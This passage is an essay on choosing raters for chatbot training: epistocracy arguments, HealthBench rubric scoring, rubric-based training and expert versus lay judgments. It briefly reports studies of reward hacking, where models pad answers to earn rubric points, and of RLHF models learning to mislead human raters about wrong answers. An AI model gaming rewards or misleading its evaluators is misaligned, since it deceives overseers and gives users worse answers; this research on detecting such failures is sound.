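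All of these calculations need a right answer. If one person advises the cancer patient to stop treatment, another to continue it and a third to wait a month, there may be no true value from which to measure their errors. The same limit applies to a better-known result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which people often cite as proof that diverse groups outperform able ones. Romaniega notes that the result assumes that everyone ranks the possible outcomes the same way. That assumption is reasonable for an engineering problem but not for politics, where people with different values may never agree on which outcome is best.

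Public opinion is an intermediate case. The share of people who object to an answer is a fact, even if the objection is a matter of taste. If 40 percent of a country objects but 70 percent of its professionals do, a developer who hires only professionals will overestimate that share by about 30 percentage points, however many it hires.

### Should those who know more decide?

When better measurement can't settle a question, people dispute who is entitled to settle it. Political philosophers have argued about this mainly in debates about voting. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan defends a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in which people would have to show some competence before voting.

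Brennan starts with a jury that convicts a defendant while ignoring the evidence, or because he is Muslim. Even if the defendant is guilty, he has no duty to accept the verdict, and the state would wrong him by enforcing it. Brennan concludes that when a decision has high stakes and the state imposes it by force, people have a right to have competent people make it competently. He applies the same standard to voters because they choose who controls the police, the courts and the army. Competent decisions elsewhere don't justify imposing a careless one on the person it harms, just as a defendant need not accept a bad verdict because most juries do their job.

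Excluding incompetent voters could make the electorate richer, whiter or more male. Brennan answers this objection by comparing voters to surgeons. If poverty keeps members of an oppressed group out of medical school, the poverty is unjust, but the law requiring surgeons to have a medical degree is still sound. An AI company could defend a rater pool of licensed doctors in the same way.

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) gives the best-known reply. He accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the better ones, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than a patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

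Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis for its authority. He requires a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and he doesn't count views such as a belief in one race's right to rule others as reasonable. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), he applied the test to college graduates and economists. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups' education outweighs whatever biases come with it, and he thinks the possibility of such doubt is enough, without proof that the biases exist. The worry about expert raters who went to similar schools and work in similar offices has the same form.

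Estlund thinks knowledge is relevant to politics. A coin toss would give citizens equal influence over the result, because none of them would have any, but few people would accept laws made that way. He wants a procedure that does better than chance and that reasonable people can accept, and he takes the jury as his model.

Brennan answers that he argues only against incompetent people being bosses, which disqualifies some people without giving experts or anyone else a right to rule. This avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but he still has to draw a line between competent and incompetent, and reasonable people will disagree about where it belongs. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that a voting age of 18 faces the same objection, since some 17-year-olds would vote more wisely than some adults, and most people regard that as a minor injustice at worst.

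A test may also measure the wrong thing. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, observes that parents do rather badly in polls about how to raise healthy, educated children. Many of them may still make good decisions for their own children, so a low score is weak evidence of bad judgment.

Both arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to chatbots, because the philosophers are discussing laws that the state enforces, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's advice. The arguments would apply more fully if a government office used a model to decide who receives benefits. But one of Brennan's examples applies directly to chatbots. He imagines a physician who picks a drug by reading letters in alphabet soup, and argues that this wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one. Similarly, a developer that lets uninformed raters decide which dosage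 advice sounds best takes an unreasonable risk with its users, even if they are free to ignore the advice. On high-stakes factual questions, this seems a good reason to exclude raters who don't know the subject, but it gives the remaining raters no special standing on questions of value.

### Is there moral expertise?

Some questions of value may have experts. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) describes two common ways to deny this. One is to say that answers to political questions are only personal preferences, so there is nothing to know. The other is to say that true answers exist but everyone knows them about equally well.

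Estlund finds both hard to believe. He uses "moral truth" in a very modest sense. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who believes some things are unjust accepts truths of this kind. Almost everyone thinks some people are much worse than others at recognizing them.

If so, moral expertise exists, at least in a thin sense, but it is hard to identify who has it. Estlund opens his book with a remark by John Stuart Mill about two people, one wiser than the other: "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is". In medicine, outcomes help. Even colleagues who disagree about everything else will eventually stop trusting a surgeon whose patients keep dying. Ethics has no comparable record, and if ten ethicists agree about ending chemotherapy, they may agree only because they had similar teachers.

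This doesn't make all moral judgments equally good. A person who has spent years with dying patients may know what the last months are like and which regrets are common, and someone trained in philosophy may notice that two of a patient's principles conflict. People also agree more easily on who judges very badly than on who judges best. A developer therefore has better grounds for removing a rater who thinks one race should rule another than for giving extra weight to a professor of ethics. Even if moral experts exist, hiring oncologists is not a reliable way to find them, because an oncologist's license certifies medical knowledge.

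### Dividing one rating into several

Coyne therefore proposes that developers replace the single overall judgment with separate ratings, each from people suited to the question. For the answer about chemotherapy, oncologists would check the survival figures. A sample of people from the user's country would rate whether the tone is offensive. Company staff, or raters trained to think like them, would judge the house style. A representative panel would decide whether a chatbot should recommend a choice or only describe the options.

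This requires more raters and more computing. Coyne thinks it may be worthwhile because "helpfulness" alone covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. He cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings.

A harder problem is that somebody has to decide which questions are factual, and whoever decides can often determine the result. Suppose the question is whether a treatment that adds three months of life is "worthwhile". A company that files this under medicine hands a question of value to doctors, perhaps without noticing. If it files the question under style instead, it keeps the decision for itself, because Coyne accepts that developers have a right to choose how their products talk.

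His own examples show how difficult the sorting is. He considers whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He acknowledges that the winner is a matter of fact, but he would still give the decision to a representative body because refusing has consequences for democracy. On a careful reading, the panel would be voting on whether the chatbot should answer, not on who won. That distinction is sound, but a panel that voted for silence would still be keeping a well-documented fact from users. A developer could limit the damage by letting the panel choose between answering and declining, but never approve a false answer. This would fit Coyne's view that a panel's discretion may have limits.

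He discusses a question closely related to the sorting problem, which is who decides how much each separate rating should count. He replies that raters who give a single overall rating already weigh accuracy against tone and everything else, so going back to one rating would not avoid the problem. He adds that designers, experts or a representative panel could decide the weighting.

When raters make one overall choice, they each decide privately which parts depend on expertise and which on values. They do this differently and leave no record. If a company asked separate questions instead, outsiders could see that it had asked oncologists whether three extra months of life are worthwhile, and could object. The company could also send questions that are hard to classify to both doctors and the public, with the same survival figures attached. If the two groups still disagreed after understanding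 the figures, the disagreement would probably be about values, and the doctors' licenses would no longer be a reason to prefer their answer.

The second part is less satisfying, because someone must choose who settles the weighting, and someone must choose that person in turn. In practice, the company that builds the model has the final say, so Coyne's authority role also depends on the company's consent. If the company can withdraw that consent after a vote it dislikes, the vote is only advisory.

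## How developers choose experts and use their judgments

Before a company can have experts judge facts, it has to decide who counts as an expert, and machine-learning researchers often don't explain this in their papers. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers that describe building a system and mention experts or non-experts. They searched titles in dblp, an index of more than six million computer science publications, for phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert". They split the papers between them, both reviewing a tenth as a check, and noted how each paper defined expertise and what the experts did.

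Of the 112 papers, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert, and in 29 of those, a definition could not be inferred from the rest of the paper. In one case, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

Researchers who explained why they considered someone an expert usually cited formal qualifications, which in 42 papers were education or professional standing. Some also counted years of work, but few looked for knowledge gained outside schools and professions. Díaz and Smith describe one study that did, in which community members and social work students labeled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognized details of gang disputes that the students missed, even though the students had formal training and some coaching from the community members.

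Experts also had little influence over the systems. They mostly labeled data or supplied facts, and Díaz and Smith found only four cases where experts helped decide what a system should predict and how people should use it.

The review is limited evidence about chatbots because it covers only published papers with the search phrases in their titles. Many of those papers predate RLHF, and most hiring of expert raters happens inside companies, not in published research.

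### Selection by career

OpenAI was much more specific about the professionals it hired for GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models do office work such as preparing slide decks and spreadsheets. Candidates needed at least four years in their occupation and a resume showing recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The average expert had 14 years of experience. OpenAI lists some of their former employers, including Goldman Sachs, Apple, Massachusetts General Hospital, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, Kmart and Budget Rent a Car.

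OpenAI used US statistics to choose the occupations. It selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, and within them the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay.

These rules favor people who have succeeded by employers' standards. Promotion is fairly good evidence of skill, but it also reflects what managers like, and a skilled accountant who never wanted to manage anyone would have had a weaker application. OpenAI chose its 2022 contractors partly for agreeing with its own researchers, but for GDPval it relied much more on the judgment of applicants' previous employers.

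The experts' taste affected the results. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that they often considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models OpenAI tested in 2025, and experts judged 47.6 percent of its work at least as good as the human's. It was particularly strong on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, which suggests that presentation had a considerable effect on the ratings. Experienced professionals may be right to care about presentation, since a client may reject a badly formatted report, but this preference reflects what offices expect and has little to do with whether the figures are correct.

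Each of these comparisons took an expert more than an hour on average. Human graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent among OpenAI's 2022 contractors on much simpler work. Each new model also requires a new round of comparisons. Developers can avoid this by having experts write a rubric once. A rubric lists what a good answer contains, usually with points attached to each criterion, and a model can then apply it to as many answers as the developers like.

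### How HealthBench turns a doctor's opinion into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical example. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compare it with their own Chinese test and give its size as 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. It works as follows:

1. A conversation ends with a message from a patient or health worker. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and 85 percent are in English, according to Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*.
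2. Physicians list what a good answer should include or avoid, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, and give each criterion between −10 and +10 points.
3. The model under test writes an answer.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, reads the answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it.
5. A program adds up the points and divides by the highest total an answer could earn.

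*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's protocol, writes the last step as a formula:

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ (counting only positive wⱼ in the lower sum)

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Negative criteria describe faults, so meeting one subtracts points.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a case that their company's medical assistant handled badly. A health worker writes that a patient with hemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment.

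| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The answer earned −3 out of a possible 25 points, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have earned 17 points, or 0.68. That one sentence raises the score by 0.8 because the rubric adds points for the advice and subtracts points for leaving it out. The physicians who set the points chose that weight, which may well be right for an emergency.

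Versions of *HealthBench* differ in how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise them to zero, so a slightly harmful answer and a very harmful one can both score zero. The version in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, keeps negative scores for single answers and limits only the average to between 0 and 1.

Each conversation's points are divided by the possible total, so only the relative weights within a rubric matter, and doubling every number leaves the score unchanged. Every conversation also counts equally in the final average. A criterion worth 5 points therefore makes up half of a conversation's score if the positive points add up to 10, but only a twentieth if they add up to 100.

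The physicians' backgrounds are less clear than their number. Liu and Liu say they come from 60 countries, while Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports OpenAI's statement that they "have practiced in 60 countries". A doctor who practiced in Nigeria and now works in Boston could account for two of the 60, so the figure doesn't show where the physicians live or how many have worked in each country.

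The criteria favor thorough answers. According to Inspect Evals, 39 percent concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, and 8 percent the quality of communication. Physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored only 0.13, while those who could use OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48. In Zheng and colleagues' Chinese test, physicians who wrote their own answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria per case. These low scores probably reflect brevity rather than incompetence, since a rubric lists everything a doctor can think of that an ideal answer might contain, and a busy doctor writes something shorter. A model trained to score highly would then learn to give more exhaustive answers than the doctors whose judgment it is supposed to copy.

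The grading model may also apply a criterion differently than its author intended. Physicians checked the grading on 34 criteria that many conversations share. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the physicians' labels, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and the average physician 0.65, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). These scores are reassuring for the shared criteria, but the check didn't cover criteria written for a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 35,028 of them, about 85 percent, were of this kind. Many are probably easy to grade, such as whether an answer mentions a certain drug.

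### From testing to training

A rubric score can also replace the reward model's score in training. A grading model marks each of the chatbot's answers against the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes this method for subjects where no program can check whether an answer is right.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used HealthBench itself for training. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,000 of the 5,000 conversations, chosen at random, and kept the other 1,000 for testing. Points that physicians had assigned for a test therefore directly determined what the models learned. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (October 2026) also uses grading models for both training and evaluation.

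There is much less evidence about commercial chatbots. In the CNN article *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold reports that Mercor's experts write a rubric after consulting others in their field and use it to grade answers, and that the results are used in training that aims for good grades. One of the experts, Alice Chiao, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Gold doesn't say which chatbots she works on.

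| Expert judgments | Known use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval comparisons | Testing by OpenAI | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| HealthBench rubrics | Testing by OpenAI | Fierce Healthcare |
| 4,000 HealthBench conversations with rubrics | Training by outside researchers | *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* |
| Rubrics by Mercor's experts | Training for AI companies | Gold (press report) |

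The first two rows are not evidence of what OpenAI trains on. A test can still influence a model, because a company may release whichever version scores highest, but this influence is far weaker than that of grading every answer during training.

Gold also reports a case where the experts' shared background was the problem. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humor magazine at Harvard University, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told her that humor varies by place and that the work needed people who knew what was funny in each place. Comedians from one American university could write clear criteria and still teach the model a narrow sense of humor. Foody's solution would add more kinds of experts, but a comedian from Manila, for example, might not share the tastes of most people there.

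Training on rubrics has a further weakness called reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn points without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained medical models with its own rubrics, in which 90.2 percent of criteria rewarded including something and only 8.6 percent concerned leaving something out. Under such a rubric, a model usually gains by adding material and seldom loses by it. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 percent. When the researchers used it as a separate check, they found the same patterns in weaker form, and its scores rose during training and then leveled off. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy for models whose scores rise while their answers get worse. Anything the experts leave off a rubric has no effect on the score, so what they tend to notice matters more than it would in an overall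 judgment.

### Whose weights count

The points assigned to each criterion matter a lot, even when experts agree about the facts. In an invented example, someone in a mental-health crisis writes to a chatbot, and two physicians write rubrics with the same two criteria. The first physician gives "urges emergency care" 8 points and "keeps the person talking" 2. The second gives them 3 and 7.

| Answer | Score from the first physician | Score from the second physician | Average |
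|---|---|---|---|
| Only urges emergency care | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Only keeps the person talking | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

The two rubrics rank the answers in opposite orders, even though both physicians think both criteria are good and would agree on which answer meets which. An answer that meets both criteria scores 1 under either rubric, so the weights matter only when an answer meets just one. That can easily happen here, because firmly telling someone to call an ambulance may end the conversation.

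If the two physicians had compared the answers directly, the preference data would contain one choice for each answer. Trained on those two records alone, the reward model would score the answers equally. But if only the first physician writes the rubric, the answer that urges emergency care scores 0.6 higher every time. If the chatbot writes a thousand answers to this message during training, the first physician's weights will apply to all of them, and the second physician's view won't affect any of the scores. A rubric's author therefore has more influence over how answers to a prompt are scored than a rater, whose choice is one record among many thousands.

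One author has less influence over a whole dataset. HealthBench has about 19 conversations per physician, so if each conversation had a single author, one doctor's unusual weights would affect about 0.4 percent of the test. Unusual weights in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but a preference that most physicians share would remain, just as shared errors do in Page's formula. For example, doctors might generally favor sending people to the emergency room because of their training or fear of lawsuits, though this is a guess.

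Rubrics have an advantage over comparisons because their weights are visible. Coyne wanted developers to separate factual judgments from value judgments, and a rubric already does some of this. A developer could keep the physicians' criteria, ask a panel of the public to set the points, and see whether the ranking of models changed. This isn't possible with comparisons that record only which answer a rater preferred.

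### Guidelines, review and teams

Many rubric projects give a single expert much less freedom than the invented example suggests. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work among 14 clinicians in China. Two defined the tasks, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Every criterion that made a medical claim needed a traceable source, and doctors with a direct conflict of interest could not take part in the final decision on that criterion.

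Other developers give the points a smaller role or drop them. In Zheng and colleagues' test, every case has 30 criteria of equal value, which could include some from a shared bank of 73 general ones. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test, had experts break reference answers into small claims and rate the importance of each, but used those ratings only as a secondary measure. People who had not written the claims reviewed them.

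Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, call rubrics written by hand subjective and use an AI system instead of individual doctors to derive the criteria from an official lung cancer guideline. The system sorts what an answer should contain into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have items, and a single catastrophic error fails the whole answer. The test has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

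These methods protect well against one doctor's mistakes and eccentricities. A reviewer can catch a wrong dose, and a guideline can show that a favorite treatment has little evidence behind it. The view that individual experts have little influence is therefore quite plausible for carefully reviewed medical facts.

It is less plausible for priorities. Even with equal points, an author can give one thing more weight than another by writing more criteria about it. The first physician in the invented example could split emergency care into four criteria, such as giving a phone number and saying how urgent the call is, and write only one for keeping the person talking. An answer that met only the four emergency criteria would score 0.8 again. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that with equal points a dangerous omission loses no more points than a minor one.

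Some projects deliberately let criteria writers decide how much each criterion is worth. The written rules for *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, make the criteria clearer by requiring full sentences and discouraging partial credit, but they let the writer award or deduct up to 10 points for each criterion according to "clinical and informational importance".

Review also varies in depth. Zheng and colleagues had a second physician look at all 2,500 of their cases, but only 10 to 30 percent of the largest group, which had about 1,800 cases, received a deeper audit. They estimate that writing the cases took roughly 30,000 physician-hours and reviewing them took another 5,000 to 10,000.

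Guidelines can introduce a national outlook. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) used peer-reviewed rubrics that mostly cite British and American guidance, and warns that they may not suit other health systems. Zheng and colleagues' shared criteria rank Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, then European and American ones. Chen and colleagues, who work in Beijing, based their lung cancer test on a guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American organization. An author who followed any of these rules carefully would have little personal influence, but the choice of guideline could still change which answer wins. Reviewers from the same profession might not object, because they use the same guidelines.

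### Do instructions matter more than who the raters are?

A stronger version of the argument is that what developers ask raters to do matters more than who the raters are. The closest evidence is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which analyzed physicians' judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. The physician's identity explained 2.4 percent of the variation in those judgments, while the criterion explained 15.8 percent. Most of the rest depended on the particular case.

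A written criterion is a kind of instruction, so the result fits the argument. But some criteria are easier to meet than others, which would also produce differences between them. All the raters were physicians, so the study also can't show how crowdworkers would have applied the same criteria. A direct test would give physicians and crowdworkers the same two sets of instructions and check whether changing the instructions or changing the raters altered more of the judgments.

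Even if instructions clearly proved more important than who does the grading, the choice of experts would still matter, because experts who write rubrics are writing the instructions that the grading model follows. In the invented crisis, almost any doctor could check whether an answer urged emergency care, but the decision to make this worth 8 points would depend heavily on which doctor made it.

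## Comparing experts with lay people on the same answers

The benefit to a developer of hiring experts depends partly on why they judge answers differently from lay people, who have no professional training in the subject. Experts may notice mistakes that lay people miss. They may also apply their profession's taste or caution to an answer that contains no mistakes, and lay people may be better judges of what they themselves can understand and use. A developer has a clear reason to prefer experts only when they catch mistakes that lay people miss. But researchers have mostly compared the two groups on writing and personal advice, where it is hard to say what counts as a mistake.

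### Wrong answers that raters accepted

The best-known experiment on missed mistakes, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

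RLHF raised raters' approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. Raters also accepted many more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
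| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the people judging stories accepted slightly fewer than half of the wrong answers, the share they would have accepted by flipping a coin. After RLHF, they accepted considerably more than half. The trained model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence, and its faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote for them.

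In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average story has about 5,000. They estimate that the remaining text was not enough for the model to work out the answer to 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and supplied the full text, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. The original team defended the missing information as part of a realistic design, but their paper doesn't mention it.

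Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups in the table and did not repeat the test with human raters. They also accept that training on people's approval can reward a model for misleading them. But their results make it unsafe to cite the 2024 figures as a measure of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

The figures from before RLHF, which don't depend on the disputed training, still show experienced readers accepting more than 40 percent of the wrong answers about stories. Experts might have done better, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill. Time may explain much of the result. A 5,000-token story is perhaps 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the raters had only three minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. OpenAI's professionals spent more than an hour on each GDPval comparison.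 If a developer gives its experts an hour and its crowdworkers three minutes, some of the experts' apparent advantage will come from having more time to read.

### Comfort and agreement

A study of emotional support allows a more direct comparison. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Raters then looked for nine behaviors that fall into three groups. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's view of what happened and who is to blame. If someone writes that a friend canceled dinner because she doesn't care, "that must have hurt" is soothing, "she may have been exhausted" is reframing,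 and "you're right, she doesn't value you" is endorsing.

Two raters from a university counseling program each judged 60 answers. Ninety-four US adults from Prolific, a platform for research participants, judged the same 60 and another 30, with about three people rating each answer. For cases where both experts agreed, the table compares their judgment with that of the lay majority.

| Behavior | Lay majority saw it when both experts did | Lay majority did not see it when neither expert did |
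|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters often saw comfort where the experts saw none, and missed agreement with the user that both experts had noticed. They may have judged mainly by tone, since an answer can sound equally warm when it takes the user's side and when it consoles them.

The evidence that endorsing is especially hard to spot is weaker. The 60 percent is 18 of 30 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 42 to 75 percent, so lay raters may be no worse at spotting endorsing than reframing. The experts often disagreed about endorsing too, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.40.

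Lay raters may also have struggled because the task was new to them. Each rated only three answers, so they had far less practice than the experts. Two AI models that applied the nine definitions agreed with the experts' average rating for endorsing at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay average. The models may have learned some clinical knowledge in training, but they have no experience treating patients. Part of what the experts added may therefore come from applying the definitions carefully.

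Overlooking an endorsement also differs from overlooking a wrong dose because the endorsement may be justified. Chi and colleagues note that agreement can be the right response when someone has been treated unfairly. Clinical training may help a rater notice that an answer takes sides, but the rater still has to decide whether taking sides is appropriate.

Across nearly 9,000 answers judged by the two AI models, the friend version contained more endorsement and less reframing than the therapist version. A developer who asked lay raters only for an overall score would probably have missed this difference, because they rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Only the lay raters scored helpfulness, so the experts might also have found the two versions equally helpful.

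### A trained writer's taste

In creative writing, experts and lay readers can reach opposite verdicts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The human imitations came from 28 writers in leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. These writers and 516 college graduates from Prolific judged the results, though no writer judged their own work. Judges saw one human and one AI passage, each up to 450 words, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage or, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. Three MFA writers and about 20 of the Prolific graduates judged each pair.

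ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote one set of AI passages from the same instructions and sample excerpts given to the human writers. ChatGPT wrote a second set after the researchers trained it further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues give their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. For the MFA writers' judgments of quality in the first set of passages, the ratio is 0.13. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the ordinary odds. The writers therefore chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time, rather than the 12 percent you would get by reading 0.13 as ordinary odds. The first two rows below use this conversion, which also reproduces the published percentages in the last two.

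| AI passage and question | MFA writers who chose AI | Other graduates who chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Trained on the author, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

All of these readers had been to college, so a general difference in education can't explain the gap. Careless clicking by the graduates can't fully explain it either. Although they rarely agreed with one another, their 57 percent is reliably higher than the 50 percent that random choices would have produced. The researchers also required a written reason for each choice and screened out people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

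This is partly because the MFA writers disliked clichés. The more strongly a detection program identified a passage as AI-written, the less they liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for 16 percent of that effect. After the further training, the program flagged only 3 percent of the AI passages, down from 97 percent, and the MFA writers preferred the AI passages too.

A cliché is hard to classify as a mistake or a matter of taste, because recognizing one takes experience, but how much it should count against a passage depends on taste. Someone who has read hundreds of short stories will recognize a worn-out phrase that a reader meeting it for the first time may enjoy. Similarly, professional copy-editors in Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, mostly highlighted the same weak passages but seldom agreed on whether a whole text was "slop" (low-quality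 AI writing).

The MFA writers may also have favored the kind of prose their programs teach. None judged their own passages, but the human-written ones they judged came from others in the group.

A reward model would learn different preferences from the two groups. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the MFA writers' choices about quality in the first set put the human passages about one point ahead, while the graduates' choices put the AI passages 0.3 ahead. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider the graduates more representative of people who buy books. A developer that wants to please book buyers has little reason to follow the MFA writers, unless it expects readers to grow tired of the clichés too.

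### Advice that people would act on

Lay people could plausibly know better than lawyers which legal advice they would be able to follow. In two of the experiments in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay participants who did not know the source of the advice were more willing to act on an AI model's advice than on lawyers'. The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so the participants may simply have found shorter advice easier to use.

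The paper suggests that participants instead mistook complex language for good advice. The comparison may also have put the lawyers at a disadvantage, because they don't usually answer a legal problem in one paragraph. People can also be willing to act on advice that is legally wrong.

Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because it seems to have hurt the human expert in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025). The task was to advise a client in a consumer dispute on remedies ranging from contacting the other side to filing a case online. The expert scored below every AI model, perhaps because the answer was concise and lacked the "exhaustive detail" of the best AI answers. But in their comments, evaluators praised the expert's advice as more personal and closer to practical reality. A score that rewards detail will favor a longer list of remedies,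 even though it may be more important for a client to know which step to take first.

These results compare AI advice with human advice, so they don't show whether a lawyer and a client would rank the same answers differently. A lawyer might reject a clear, practical answer because it overlooks a filing deadline, an omission the client would have no way of noticing. The client's willingness to follow the advice would make that mistake more harmful.

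### Where experts and lay people agree

Experts and lay people did not divide in this way over counseling answers. For *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists answered questions. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 US adults from Prolific and 23 licensed therapists. Each person rated both answers to three questions, and the researchers did not mention AI until the ratings were finished.

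Both groups rated the AI answers higher than the therapists' answers for clarity, support, respect and how well they answered the question. The therapists also considered the AI answers more professionally acceptable. The therapists' answers scored better on a standard readability formula, so ease of reading alone does not explain either group's ratings.

The therapists' ratings are weaker evidence because there are so few ratings. Therapists made only 23 comparisons for each AI model, while the other adults made 150. After a strict correction for the number of statistical tests, all 15 lay results remain significant, but only three of the therapists' 18 do, all for Gemini. Still, all 18 of the therapists' results favored AI.

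The choice of material may have made agreement between therapists and lay people more likely. Wang and colleagues checked that none of the answers contained harmful content, so the therapists had little chance to catch a dangerous answer that lay people had missed. The human answers were also therapists' posts on a message board, which may have been worse than what those therapists would tell their own patients.

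High ratings did not mean that participants trusted AI, and a developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed this in both groups. About 76 percent of the lay participants said they would rather take a mental-health question to a human therapist. Among the therapists, 70 percent were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the kind of advice given in therapy.

Professionals also favored AI in *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026). For 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches, counselors and other professionals compared AI replies with two highly rated comments from Reddit users. They ranked the replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the top-voted comments, and the gap widened when they were asked about long-term benefit.

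Reddit users had voted only on one another's comments and might also have preferred the AI replies if they had seen them, so we can't conclude that the professionals disagreed with them. Kumar and colleagues also concede that the people they call experts may not technically be experts. The result is better evidence that AI advice appeals to people who give advice at work than that professionals and lay people judge advice differently.

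### Pay, practice and results

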